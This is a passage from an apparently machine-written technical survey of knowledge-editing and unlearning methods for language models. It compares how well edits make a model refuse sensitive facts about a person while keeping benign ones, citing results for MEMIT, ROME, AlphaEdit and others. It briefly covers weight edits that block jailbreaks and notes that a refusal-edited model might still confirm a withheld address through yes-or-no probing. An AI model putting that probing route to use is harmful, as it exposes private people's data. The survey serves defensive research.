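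Here $f$ is a nonlinear function and the $A$ matrices are learned. $z_r$ should hold what the model needs for the edited fact, and $z_u$ what it needs for the subject's other facts. The first loss term trains the module so that, when each vector replaces $h_s$, the model outputs the edited relation's object from $z_r$ and the other objects from $z_u$. A second term pushes the two vectors apart. A third requires that $A_5z_r+A_6z_u$ reproduce the original $h_s$, so that the split loses no information.

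To make an edit, the developer searches for a change to $z_r$ alone that produces the new answer, then recombines the two parts to get the target value. The weight update also has to leave $z_u$ nearly unchanged. With that requirement added to MEMIT's objective, the solution is

$$\hat W=W+(A_3^\top A_3+I)^{-1}\,\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}}$ is MEMIT's formula applied to the new target. The extra factor shrinks the change along directions that $A_3$ reads strongly. Suppose the output has two entries and $A_3$ reads only the second, with strength 3. A change of (4, 2) then becomes (4, 0.2), because the second entry is divided by $1+3^2$.

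The factor acts on the matrix's output and does not change the key. Ada's profession question therefore still receives exactly the same change as her address question, and DiKE relies on later layers to read different parts of that change. The algebra of key collision does not rule this out, and DiKE's results are evidence that it happens to some extent in real models.

However, the split is less specific to the edited relation than it looks. The derivation drops the nonlinear function $f$ to reach a closed form, and the relation term $A_4h_r$ then cancels. The extra factor is therefore the same matrix for every edit, whether the developer wants to change Ada's address and protect her profession or the reverse. The relation affects only the search for the value.

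DiKE had the best average in all three models, with efficacy between 97% and 99%. Its reported gain of up to 8.3% over the best competing method is a relative increase, from 50.8% to 55.0% in GPT-2 XL. Compared with MEMIT, DiKE prevented between a third and nearly half of the damage, but its scores were still 10 to 16 points below those of the unedited models. When neither the subject nor the relation was in the module's training data, DiKE scored 72.2% on the hard pairs in LLaMA 3, compared with 69.3% for AlphaEdit and 46.0% for ROME. A developer who used DiKE for Ada should therefore still expect to lose some benign facts about her, and would have to test the model to find out which.

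### Locality scores that hardly move

Adding questions about Ada to the usual test would not be enough if the scoring is poor. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) find three faults in the scoring. The tests compare the edited model's output with a fixed reference answer, which the model may never have known or may phrase differently. Answers of several tokens earn partial credit for fluency, because the model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts" whatever the question. Each answer also counts only as right or wrong, so the score can miss a large shift in the model's predictions.

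They checked how often this matters with 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset that many editing papers use. Unedited LLaMA 3 8B agreed with the reference answer on 33% of the questions, and on those it passed a strict word-for-word test 0.5% of the time. On the questions where it disagreed, it still got 37.6% of the reference answer's tokens right when the test supplied the preceding ones.

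Liu and colleagues then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in one batch and varied $\lambda$, the weight on old knowledge, from 150 to 1.5 million. They measured how often the edited and unedited models had the same most probable next token after a question. On CounterFact, this agreement was 95.4% at the largest $\lambda$ and 74.1% at the smallest, while the standard locality score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%. On ZsRE, agreement fell to 29.4%, but the standard score was higher after editing than before.

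The choice of measure changes which method looks safer. On ZsRE, AlphaEdit beat MEMIT on the usual token score, 45.3% to 43.3%, but its predictions matched the unedited model's only 32.6% of the time, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT. The standard scores ranked ten editing methods in almost unrelated orders on the two datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.10. Measures that compare the model with itself before and after the edit gave much more consistent rankings, with an average correlation of 0.82.

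Part of this case is a little circular, because $\lambda$ penalises changes from the unedited model, so a measure of those changes will track it. The stable rankings don't depend on $\lambda$ and are better evidence. The proposed measures also cover only the first token of an answer, and the experiments used questions unrelated to the edit. A developer could still apply the measures to Ada, because comparing the model's predictions for "Ada Merrin's profession is" before and after the edit requires only the prompt, not a reference answer.

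### Answers that begin correctly and then go wrong

A first-token comparison misses errors that come later in the answer. For example, in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (ACL, 2026), Gu, Zhang and colleagues edited a model to answer "yes" when asked whether the basketball player Klay Thompson had ever changed teams. Asked the same about his teammate Steph Curry, the edited model wrote that Curry had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors, although he had only played for the Golden State Warriors. The edit still received perfect scores for success and locality. This damage reached a related subject, so an edit about Ada may also damage facts about Ada's colleagues.

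To see whether such cases are common, Gu and colleagues had people rate full answers to 20 edited questions and related ones from 0 to 5. A 3 meant the answer began with a factual error, and a 5 meant it was essentially correct. For one set of related questions, the average fell from 3.60 to 2.90 after AlphaEdit edits, although standard locality was 96.2%. With MEMIT it fell from 3.70 to 2.75, with locality at 81.6%. The sample is small, and scores on that set ranged from 2.50 to 3.70 across methods before any editing, so the comparison between methods is weak. However, quality fell for all three methods on every set of questions.

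For a larger test, they measured how much a model's answers vary. They worded each edited question six ways, sampled five answers to each wording, and converted the answers into vectors. The uncertainty score averages two distances, one between answers to the same wording and one between the average answers to different wordings. The score rose after editing in every combination of model, method and dataset. For ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, it rose by between 12% and 86%.

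This shows that edited facts are unstable, but it is weaker evidence of damage to other facts, because the questions were rewordings of the edited fact. The score also rose by 16% to 79% for IKE, a method that puts examples in the prompt and doesn't change the weights, so a rise alone doesn't indicate damaged weights.

Their theory concerns protected activations, which are inputs to the edited matrix whose outputs should stay the same. If the weight change is $UV^\top$, the output for a protected input $z$ changes by $UV^\top z$, so that output is preserved only if $z$ has almost no overlap with the directions in $V$. When they added a penalty for this overlap, using five randomly chosen entities, ROME's search failed to converge within 1,000 steps once the penalty's weight exceeded 0.05.

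They conclude that an edit can meet both aims only if the protected keys are parallel to the edited one. This seems backwards. If the keys are linearly independent, one matrix can map each of them to any chosen value, and a conflict is unavoidable only when the keys coincide. Protecting Jonas Pell while editing Ada is therefore possible in principle.

They also removed the KL term from ROME's search for a value. Efficacy fell from 96.22% to 96.20% and locality from 98.39% to 98.28%. They take this as a sign that the term has little effect in a single edit. But the locality test used unrelated inputs, so it didn't measure whether the term protects the subject's other facts.

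### Editing spreads too far, unlearning too little

Unlearning methods tend to fail in the opposite way. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, an unlearning method based on further training, on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. They organised facts from economics, physics, history and biology into hierarchies, from broad concepts to specific instances. After changing facts at one level, they tested the models on those facts and connected ones.

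In open-ended answers, which GPT-4o judged, they found the following failures, in percent:

| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes spread to related facts | 35 | 15 |
| The model still gives the old fact | 20 | 35 |
| New contradictions with related facts | 30 | 12 |
| Worse performance on unrelated tasks | 18 | 10 |

For Ada, the first row corresponds to a model that loses her profession, and the second to one that still reveals her address.

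Unlearning may seem to disturb other facts less partly because it is less effective at changing the targeted ones, just as MEMIT's locality was highest where its edits failed. Unlearning raised accuracy on the changed facts by at most 30 points, while editing raised it to 50–60% in economics. The unlearning runs also trained the models on replacement facts, so their results may not apply to methods that only delete facts.

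Luo and colleagues say in their summary that editing spreads most for broad concepts, but in their results section they say it spreads most for specific ones. This contradiction doesn't affect the overall contrast between editing and unlearning, but it means a developer can't use the study to judge which kinds of fact are most at risk.

### Facts that ought to change

A defender of editing could reply that some of this spreading is desirable. If Ada leaves Acme to teach at a school, a model that still gives Acme's office as her place of work is wrong. A test that counts every change as damage would penalise an edit that corrects this.

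RippleEdits, a benchmark that several of these studies use, therefore tests both. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains its criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. After the edit, the model should change its answer about the profession of Prince's sibling, and it should name the new sibling even when the question calls Prince "Prince Roger Nelson". Facts about Prince that don't depend on his siblings should stay the same, a criterion the benchmark calls relation specificity.

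Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, turn this distinction into two rates. For each edit, they list the related facts that should change, $\mathcal C_c$, and those that should stay, $\mathcal C_s$:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal C_c|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal C_c}\mathbf 1\left[f^+_i=o_i^*\right],\qquad \text{NRR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal C_s|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal C_s}\mathbf 1\left[f_j=o_j\ \text{and}\ f^+_j\ne o_j\right]$$

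Here $f$ and $f^+$ are the answers before and after the edit, $o_i^*$ is the answer the model should now give, and $o_j$ is the one it should keep. The positive ripple rate (PRR) measures wanted propagation. The negative ripple rate (NRR) measures damage, and counts a fact only if the model knew it beforehand. On GPT-J, the rates were:

| Method | Wanted changes made (PRR) | Facts wrongly lost (NRR) |
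|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit each lost about two-thirds of the facts that should have stayed, so the reply doesn't excuse the damage. This loss is greater than in FINE-KED, perhaps because these experiments also edited the related facts that should change. GLAME, which plans its edits using a graph of related facts, made more of the wanted changes than the other methods and did the least damage, so a method can improve on both.

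Huang and colleagues' method, JNO, chooses the targets for the edited fact and its dependent facts together. It penalises large changes more heavily when an edited key resembles the key of a fact that should stay. On LLaMA 3, JNO scored 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 55.7% for AlphaEdit. Removing that penalty lowered relation specificity by 16.3 points but lowered the propagation scores by less than two, which is further evidence that a developer can reduce damage without blocking wanted changes.

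The collision also affects JNO. Its derivation shows that if a fact must stay unchanged, the largest permitted change to the edited fact is proportional to $\sqrt{1-d^2}$, where $d$ is the cosine between the two keys. For Ada's address and profession, $d$ is 1 when her name comes first, so the permitted change is zero. In practice, JNO only doubles the penalty in that case, which lets it edit the address but does some damage to the profession.

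A developer can use the same two lists to test an edit to Ada's address. Questions about her street and postcode belong on the list that should change, and questions about her profession and employer on the list that should stay. The second list should include only facts the unedited model already gives correctly. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) similarly takes its locality questions from well-known facts about the edited entity and leaves out those that other edits might change. The developer should ask each question in two forms, one with Ada's name before the relation and one with it after, and read the whole answer rather than only its first token.

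Sorting the facts is error-prone. Huang and colleagues audited the lists for 600 edits and found that about one in ten contained a misplaced or conflicting fact. When the edit is meant to make the model refuse, the sorting also depends on what the developer considers private, so the town where Ada lives could go on either list.

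## Can an edit refuse sensitive questions and leave benign ones answered?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would use MEMIT and AlphaEdit to make a model refuse something about a subject and then ask it benign questions about the same subject. Three experiments come close. *DELMAN* (Wang, Weng et al., 2025) used MEMIT's update to tie refusals to harmful words, but afterwards tested mainly the model's general abilities. *IWIBench* (von Csefalvay, Doma et al., 2026) checked other facts about the subject, but had AI models choose the weight changes rather than using a locate-and-edit method. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh et al., 2026) checked such facts most thoroughly, but only for unlearning methods that train the model further.

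### How a refusal becomes an edit target

A refusal edit follows the same procedure as any other edit, with "I don't know" as the target instead of a new fact. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, write the aim as

$$f_{\theta^*}(x)=\begin{cases}\varnothing & \text{if } x\in\mathcal X_e\\ f_{\theta_0}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f_{\theta_0}$ and $f_{\theta^*}$ are the model before and after the edit, $\mathcal X_e$ is the set of questions it should no longer answer, and $\varnothing$ is a statement of ignorance. A question about Ada's profession belongs on the second line, but the editing procedure does little to preserve its answer. ROME's search for a value protects only one prompt about her, "Ada Merrin is a", and MEMIT and AlphaEdit protect other subjects.

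### Why a refusal may spread further than a new fact

"I don't know" can follow any question, so the search for a value may produce that answer by making the model treat Ada as an unfamiliar person. Such a change is probably easier to find than one that affects only questions about addresses, because developers already train chat models to say they don't know when asked about unfamiliar names. It would also make the model refuse to give Ada's profession.

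The side effects of refusal edits may also add up across subjects. Suppose a developer makes 100 ROME edits, and each shifts the output for the same unrelated subject by 1% of the shift at the edit's own key. If the edits write different facts and their shifts are perpendicular, the total is 10% of one edit's shift, because perpendicular shifts add up with the square root of their number. If all 100 push towards the same refusal, the total is 100%. Real overlaps vary in size and sign, so much of this would cancel, but a shared target makes the side effects less likely to stay small.

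*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), which edited selected neurons in Qwen3 8B to strengthen refusals in particular domains, provides some evidence for spreading. With one way of selecting neurons, refusals of harmful prompts about crime rose from 29% to 81%, while refusals of clearly benign prompts rose only from 0% to 1%. But refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look risky, rose from 32% to 80%. The OR-Bench figure ended between 80% and 94% in seven of the eight combinations of domain and selection method, and at 40% in the other, which was in the medical domain.

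These edits changed neurons chosen for a whole domain, so they differ from a MEMIT edit to one name. But they show that a model can pass a test with clearly benign prompts and still refuse harmless questions that resemble the forbidden ones. For an edit to Ada's address, the closest harmless questions are other questions about her.

### A refusal for one word

Wang and colleagues wanted to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They used GPT-4 to pick out the harmful word or phrase in a request, such as "bomb", and computed a key for it by averaging over five generated passages that contain it. They searched for a value using a loss like ROME's, with a safe response as the target and "What is {word}?" as the neutral prompt whose answer should not change. They then used MEMIT's formula to write the value into layers 7 and 8 of Llama 2 7B and Vicuna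 7B.

The search is therefore for one value that later layers will turn into a refusal after one prompt and a definition after another. Dong and colleagues similarly searched for one value that would work for several facts about a subject. For Ada, a developer could replace the neutral prompt with "Ada Merrin's profession is".

The edits reduced the success rate of three kinds of jailbreak, in many cases to zero. The rate also fell on three sets of harmful requests that Wang and colleagues had not used for editing. General ability held up well. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, Vicuna scored 6.77 before the edits and 6.84 after, while a rival method that fine-tunes selected layers lowered the score to 3.70. But the general tests, which covered conversation, summarising and similar tasks, would rarely involve the edited words, so they are weak evidence of how the model would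 answer "What is a bomb?" or a benign question unlike the neutral prompt, such as when armies first used bombs.

Word order may also make this task easier than Ada's. In "Tell me how to build a bomb", the request comes before the harmful word, so the hidden state at "bomb" can contain some of the request's intent. In "Ada Merrin's home address is", the name comes first, so the key contains nothing about the address.

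### A refusal for one fact

IWIBench measures whether one AI model can edit another's weights by hand. The editing model has tools to read weights, change them, run the edited model and inspect its predictions, four in all, but it cannot compute gradients. One of the ten tasks is to make Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, withhold a single fact. For example, when asked for the capital of Italy, the edited model should reply "I withhold that association" instead of "Rome". The edit should not change how the model handles other attributes of Italy, nearby facts or unrelated uses of the word "Rome".

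The withholding task had nine test questions, spread over three episodes. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on two of them at its low reasoning setting, six at medium and all nine at high. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on three, and the other six editors on none. The score for each episode is

$$\max\left(0,\frac{e-b}{1-b}\right)\times r$$

where $b$ and $e$ are the shares of test questions on which the model behaves as wanted before and after the edit, and $r$ is the share of previously correct control answers that stay correct. GPT-6.1 Sol's score at the high setting was 1, so its edits did not spoil a single control answer.

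This is the best evidence that editing a model's weights can make it refuse to state one fact without harming the others, but the test was small. Each editor had one attempt per episode. Every episode had 64 general controls on arithmetic, common facts and copying, and the benchmark averaged only about a dozen other usable controls per episode, so few of the control questions can have concerned the same subject as the withheld fact.

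The result is also weak evidence about MEMIT or AlphaEdit. An editing model can try a change, test the edited model on some questions and revise the change if the answers are wrong, whereas MEMIT computes its update without checking any benign answers. The editing models also worked mainly on the rows that convert tokens into vectors and final vectors back into tokens. A change to the output rows takes effect after the model has processed the whole question, so it is not limited to the last subject token, where the key collision occurs.

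### Refusal edits compared with unlearning methods

Li and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of refusal edits with unlearning. They tested ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two editing methods that store edits outside the original weights. GRACE stores them in a lookup table, and WISE stores them in a separate memory. The four unlearning methods included gradient difference, which raises the model's error on facts to forget while training it to keep others, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer an "I don't know" answer.

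Li and colleagues used two datasets. The first has 217 questions about real authors and world facts, which the model learned in its original training, and they tried to remove 40 of these. The second, PISTOL, has 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts. They first fine-tuned the models on all 400, then tried to remove 20. The table gives the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in Llama 2 7B's answers. The unedited model scored 0.82 on the real facts and 1.00 on the contracts. A good method produces low scores on the facts to be forgotten and high scores on those to be retained.

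| Method | Real facts, forgotten | Real facts, retained | Contracts, forgotten | Contracts, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |

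ROME and MEMIT destroyed the model's ability to answer anything. Li and colleagues attribute this to the number of edits, but that can't fully explain MEMIT's failure, because MEMIT wrote 10,000 ordinary facts into GPT-J without such damage. The different model and settings may have contributed. The shared refusal may have too, if 40 edits all pushed the output in the same direction. The experiment can't separate these causes.

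AlphaEdit had the best balance between forgetting and retention on real facts. Its forgetting also carried over to rephrased questions, where it scored 0.14, compared with 0.46 for WISE and 0.52 for DPO (lower means more forgetting). On Mistral 7B it forgot less, scoring 0.26 on the facts it was meant to forget and 0.66 on those it was meant to retain.

On the contracts, AlphaEdit lost three-quarters of what it should have kept. This is probably because it uses a sample of Wikipedia to determine what to protect, and Wikipedia covers Jane Austen but not the parties to an invented contract. If so, AlphaEdit may also fail to protect benign answers about Ada, a private person whom Wikipedia is unlikely to cover. The loss could also arise because the retained questions resemble the forgotten ones more closely in the contracts than in the real facts.

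Neither dataset shows whether a refusal spreads to other facts about its subject. The real facts mostly concern different subjects. PISTOL's facts form a graph of parties and contracts, so some retained questions may well name a party that also appears in a forgotten question. Li and colleagues do not score those questions separately.

### The quality of the refusals

An edit can remove a model's answer without teaching it to refuse. When Li and colleagues asked a model edited with AlphaEdit who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, it replied "204 years ago". They therefore added a step they call self-improvement, in which the model follows instructions and examples to write its own refusal for each question before the edit. These refusals mention what the question is about, unlike a stock "I don't know".

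Twenty people then rated the answers from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and for how well they fitted the question. With self-improvement, AlphaEdit averaged 2.01 for trustworthiness and 2.12 for fit, up by 0.13 and 0.23. WISE averaged 2.93 and 3.21, and DPO, without self-improvement, averaged 2.56 and 2.38. AlphaEdit was the best of these methods at forgetting but one of the worst at refusing.

A refusal written for the question might also be less likely to spread to other questions about the same subject, depending on its wording. "I can't give Ada Merrin's home address" fits only one kind of question about her. But when asked only about the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, one of the improved models replied that it could not provide "information or recommendations" on the novel, which covers the whole book. Li and colleagues did not test whether the model would still answer other questions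 about it.

Their other recipe, query merging, uses the fact that many questions can have the same refusal. They joined several questions into one prompt and made a single edit for all of them. To rate the result they used

$$1-\text{score on forgotten facts}+\text{score on retained facts}$$

which is 2 for perfect unlearning and 1 for a model that has forgotten either nothing or everything. With 80 facts to forget, joined in fives to make 16 edits, ROME reached 1.622 and MEMIT 1.632. AlphaEdit scored 1.636, gradient difference 1.596 and DPO 1.123.

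Merging clearly keeps ROME and MEMIT from collapsing, but its success is surprising. ROME writes each edit at the end of one subject's name, so one might expect an edit made from five questions about different subjects to cover only one of them. Perhaps a refusal spreads easily among questions of the same kind. That would help with forgetting, but it could also make the model refuse questions about Ada's profession.

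### Dummy words, wrong answers and avoidance

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, compared three target responses for a question the model should no longer answer. The dummy target is the word "dummy", which earlier researchers found worked better with ROME than "I don't know". The incorrect target is a plausible false answer. The avoidant target, written by GPT-4, acknowledges the topic and then changes the subject. For a question about books by Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author, it denies any knowledge of them and recommends *Pride and Prejudice* instead.

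They edited a Llama 2 7B model that had learned about invented authors from TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark, and tried to remove a tenth of the material. They tested ROME, WISE and the prompt-based method IKE. They then compared the edited model with one that had never seen the removed authors, and counted the forgetting as successful if a statistical test for a difference between the two gave a p-value above 0.05. This is a generous rule, since failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none.

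ROME with the dummy target (0.121) and IKE with incorrect answers (0.249) both passed. No unlearning method passed, nor did any method with the avoidant target. But ROME's overall usefulness score was only 0.153 and IKE's was 0.473, compared with 0.614 for the model that was never trained on the removed authors. WISE scored about 0.61 but removed almost nothing, because the software did not apply its edits while the model was generating text.

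ROME's results bear on whether refusals spread. The table gives the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on questions it should still have answered:

| Questions to retain | Reference model | ROME, dummy | ROME, incorrect | ROME, avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other invented authors | 0.976 | 0.089 | 0.090 | 0.030 |
| Real authors | 0.923 | 0.126 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| World facts | 0.897 | 0.626 | 0.027 | 0.003 |

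With the dummy target, ROME did much more damage to answers about authors than to world facts, as expected if a generic reply spreads to other questions of the same type. However, specific false answers did even more damage. The dummy target, which was the same for every edit, was therefore the least harmful of the three, which counts against the idea that refusals must spread further than new facts. Target length confounds this comparison, because the dummy target is one word, the others are whole sentences, and ROME seems to work badly with long targets. With both of the longer targets, the edited model produced no output for some prompts.

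The retained questions are all about authors other than the forgotten ones. TOFU removes everything about an author, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can keep one fact about a person while losing another.

### Replacing leaked contact details

*Private Memorization Editing* (Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025) studies real personal data. GPT-J and two smaller GPT-Neo models had memorised email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses from the Pile, their public training text. The researchers gave each model the 50, 100 or 200 tokens that preceded one of these details in the training text and checked whether it produced the detail. With 200 tokens, GPT-J produced 537 correct email addresses.

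Their method, PME, replaces each detail with a placeholder such as "mail@domain.com". It takes its key from the last token of the 200-token passage instead of from a name. The developer first searches for a final hidden state $x^*$ that produces the placeholder, then divides it among all the layers according to how much each one contributed to the original answer. The value for layer $l$ is

$$v^{l}=\frac{p^l}{\sum_i p^i}\,x^*,\qquad p^l=\frac{x^l\cdot x^L}{\|x^L\|^2}$$

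Here $x^L$ is the original final state and $x^l$ is the running total of MLP outputs up to layer $l$, so $p^l$ measures how far that total already points towards the final state. The weight update is MEMIT's.

For comparison, they also ran ordinary MEMIT with the nearest person's name as the subject. The number of correct details that GPT-J still gave was as follows:

| Detail and prompt length | Before editing | PME | MEMIT |
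|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses, 200 tokens | 537 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone numbers, 200 tokens | 161 | 5 | 1 |
| Web addresses, 200 tokens | 168 | 2 | 16 |
| Web addresses, 50 tokens | 112 | 2 | 39 |

MEMIT therefore removes private details that belong to a person about as well as PME does. It does worse on web addresses, which is unsurprising because the nearest name in the text may have little to do with the address. MEMIT also disturbed ordinary text more. After Ruzzetti and colleagues edited all three kinds of detail together, the MEMIT-edited model's continuations of book passages had a similarity of 0.81 to the original model's, compared with 0.90 for PME. Scores on standard ability tests barely changed with either method.

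Using MEMIT to remove one person's contact details had the worrying side effect of exposing somebody else's. For each prompt length, the edited model produced between 376 and 422 contact details that it had not given before, and between one and four of these were correct. The model edited with PME produced 54 to 74 new details, none of them correct.

The researchers did not ask the edited model for other facts about the same people. The similarity scores come from general books, Wikipedia and web pages, so they would not show whether the model had forgotten someone's employer along with their email address.

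### What unlearning loses when the material overlaps

Most unlearning tests have the same gap, because the facts to keep have little to do with the facts to forget. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built the BLUR benchmark to make the two sets overlap, mainly by joining two questions in one prompt. One example combines a question about what Harry Potter sees in a magic mirror, which the model should have forgotten, with a question about a kingdom in a different series of novels.

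They tested five variants of training-based unlearning and measured how much of the original model's answer to the second question survived. In a model that had unlearned Harry Potter by gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the forgotten text, the score fell from 0.31 when they asked the second question alone to 0.14 in the joined prompt. It fell from 0.25 to 0.09 in a model that had unlearned facts about famous people, and from 0.23 to 0.06 in one that had unlearned hazardous biology and chemistry.

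These drops probably overstate the damage. Even the original model might score lower on a joined prompt, because it has to divide its answer between two questions, and the results include no such baseline. The two questions are also about unrelated subjects. For the famous people, Hu and colleagues deliberately chose retained subjects unconnected to any of them. A joined prompt about one person, such as "Where does Ada Merrin live, and what does she do?", would be a harder test.

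Peleg and colleagues did write questions about the target itself. Their benchmark, SUITE, has four topics for a model to forget: the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The two celebrity topics are close to Ada's case, since the model should forget sensitive details about a person but keep the rest. SUITE sorts the facts to keep by closeness to the topic, and the closest tier concerns the same entity. For *Challenger*, one question in this tier is what year the shuttle first flew.

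In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was trained to unlearn the disaster using a training set with no same-entity questions. The original model answered 44% of the same-entity questions. After unlearning, it answered 0% with four of the six methods, and 12% and 16% with the other two. With three of the four methods that scored 0%, the model still answered 43% to 45% of questions on more distant topics, compared with 48% before. These methods change weights by ordinary training and do not use a subject key, so same-subject damage isn't confined to locate-and-edit methods.

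Adding same-entity questions to the training data helped a lot. The next table shows averages, in percent, after Llama 3.2 3B had unlearned all four topics one after another. A fact the model was meant to forget counts as still known if the model reveals it under any wording of the question.

| Method | Forgotten facts still known | Same-entity facts kept | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 44.0 | 0.4 |
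| GradDiff | 38 | 17.3 | 84.1 |
| NPO | 29 | 24.0 | 25.3 |
| PDU | 33 | 30.7 | 79.6 |
| JensUn | 14 | 25.3 | 77.2 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 38.7 | 0.0 |

JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' own method. It trains the model towards a natural refusal on the forgotten questions and towards its original predictions on the retained ones, with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_f\,\alpha\,\mathcal L_f+\lambda_r\,\mathcal L_r,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\|+\epsilon}$$

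Here $\mathcal L_f$ and $\mathcal L_r$ are the losses for forgetting and retaining, and $g_f$ and $g_r$ are their gradients. The factor $\alpha$ keeps the larger gradient from dominating. During training, the method also starts some refusals partway through the original answer, so the model learns to stop even after it has begun to reveal a fact.

A model can therefore learn to refuse questions about Steve Jobs's illness and still answer most of the other questions about him that it could answer before. But Peleg and colleagues found the largest loss in the same-entity tier, between 2.7 and 9.4 points across three models. Judging by the percentages, that tier has only about 25 questions per topic, so small differences between methods mean little. The developer also has to write many questions about the subject in advance, and in case (a) nobody has done this for Ada.

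One explanation for the loss is entanglement, meaning that the model uses the same internal structure for what it should forget and what it should keep. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by training six small models on Wikipedia. They confined what some of the models learned from biology articles to a small group of parameters for part or all of the training, which separated biology from other topics to different degrees. They then used the same data and the same three methods to unlearn biology in every model.

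Under two of the methods, at an equal level of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much of the knowledge it was meant to keep as the best-separated models. Under the third, it lost about 1.3 times as much, with overlapping margins of error. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed other things about the models besides entanglement. The knowledge to be kept came from articles on non-biological topics, which are much easier to separate from biology than Ada's profession is from her address. When her name comes first, the hidden state at "Merrin" is the same for both facts.

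### Edits that ignore the word "not"

Another group of tests suggests that an edit often ties its output to the subject's name and largely ignores the rest of the question. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used nine editing methods to write 2,000 facts from each of four datasets into models, in batches of 100, and then tested the models with negated prompts. For example, one edit from the CounterFact dataset changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. After that edit, a model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They also made negated edits, which teach the model that her mother tongue is not English, and tested both kinds of edit with both ordinary and negated prompts.

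The table shows how often LLaMA 3 8B gave the new answer, in percent. A high figure is good in the first two rows and bad in the last two.

| Edit and test prompt | MEMIT, CounterFact | AlphaEdit, CounterFact | MEMIT, Wiki-Counterfact | AlphaEdit, Wiki-Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is", then "is" | 98.2 | 95.6 | 77.5 | 65.4 |
| "is not", then "is not" | 97.8 | 96.0 | 73.7 | 64.2 |
| "is", then "is not" | 69.4 | 73.1 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
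| "is not", then "is" | 81.5 | 83.0 | 43.6 | 36.2 |

Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that every method collapses on every dataset. On Wiki-Counterfact, the models rarely gave the new answer to a negated prompt after an ordinary edit. Language models also tend to handle negation badly without any editing, so a fairer comparison would include how often the unedited model completes the negated prompt with "French". The main results leave this out.

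The result in the last row is harder to dismiss. Teaching a model that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English usually made it answer that it is English. This happens because the search raises the probability of the word "English" after the edit prompt, whatever the prompt means, and stores the result at the end of the name, before the model has processed "is" or "is not".

A refusal edit has the same weakness in principle, because "home address" and "profession" also come after the name. But these phrases differ more in meaning than "is" and "is not" do, and later layers can partly distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues found that after ROME edits, models still answered about half of the other questions about an edited subject.

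Liu and colleagues also turned each new fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of the CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3% of the corresponding statements correctly. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%. The instruction before the statement changes the key somewhat, which may explain part of the drop. The old fact may also still be in the weights, as *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues for locate-and-edit methods in general.

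If refusal edits behave the same way, a model that declines to complete "Ada Merrin's home address is" might still answer "true" when asked whether she lives at 14 Quarry Lane. Someone who had narrowed her address down to a few streets could then find the right one by asking about each. Tests of refusal edits should therefore include sensitive yes-or-no questions, which the usual measures of efficacy and generalisation leave out.

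## Can an edit depend on the question as well as the subject?

An edit can depend on the question if it takes effect after the model has processed the relation. Methods that work this way preserve more of the subject's other facts, but they often fail on rephrased questions, which is a serious fault when the edit is meant to make the model refuse.

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit cannot make an edit depend on the question because their keys contain nothing about the relation. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) removes features that many entities share, such as being a proper noun, from the key. An edit then disturbs other entities less, but the questions about Ada's home address and her profession still have the same key.

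### Moving the edit to a later token

*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) moved the edit from the last token of the name to the last token of the relation. In "Ada Merrin's home address is", that token is "is". At that point, attention has brought in information from both the name and the words "home address", so the key differs from the one in "Ada Merrin's profession is".

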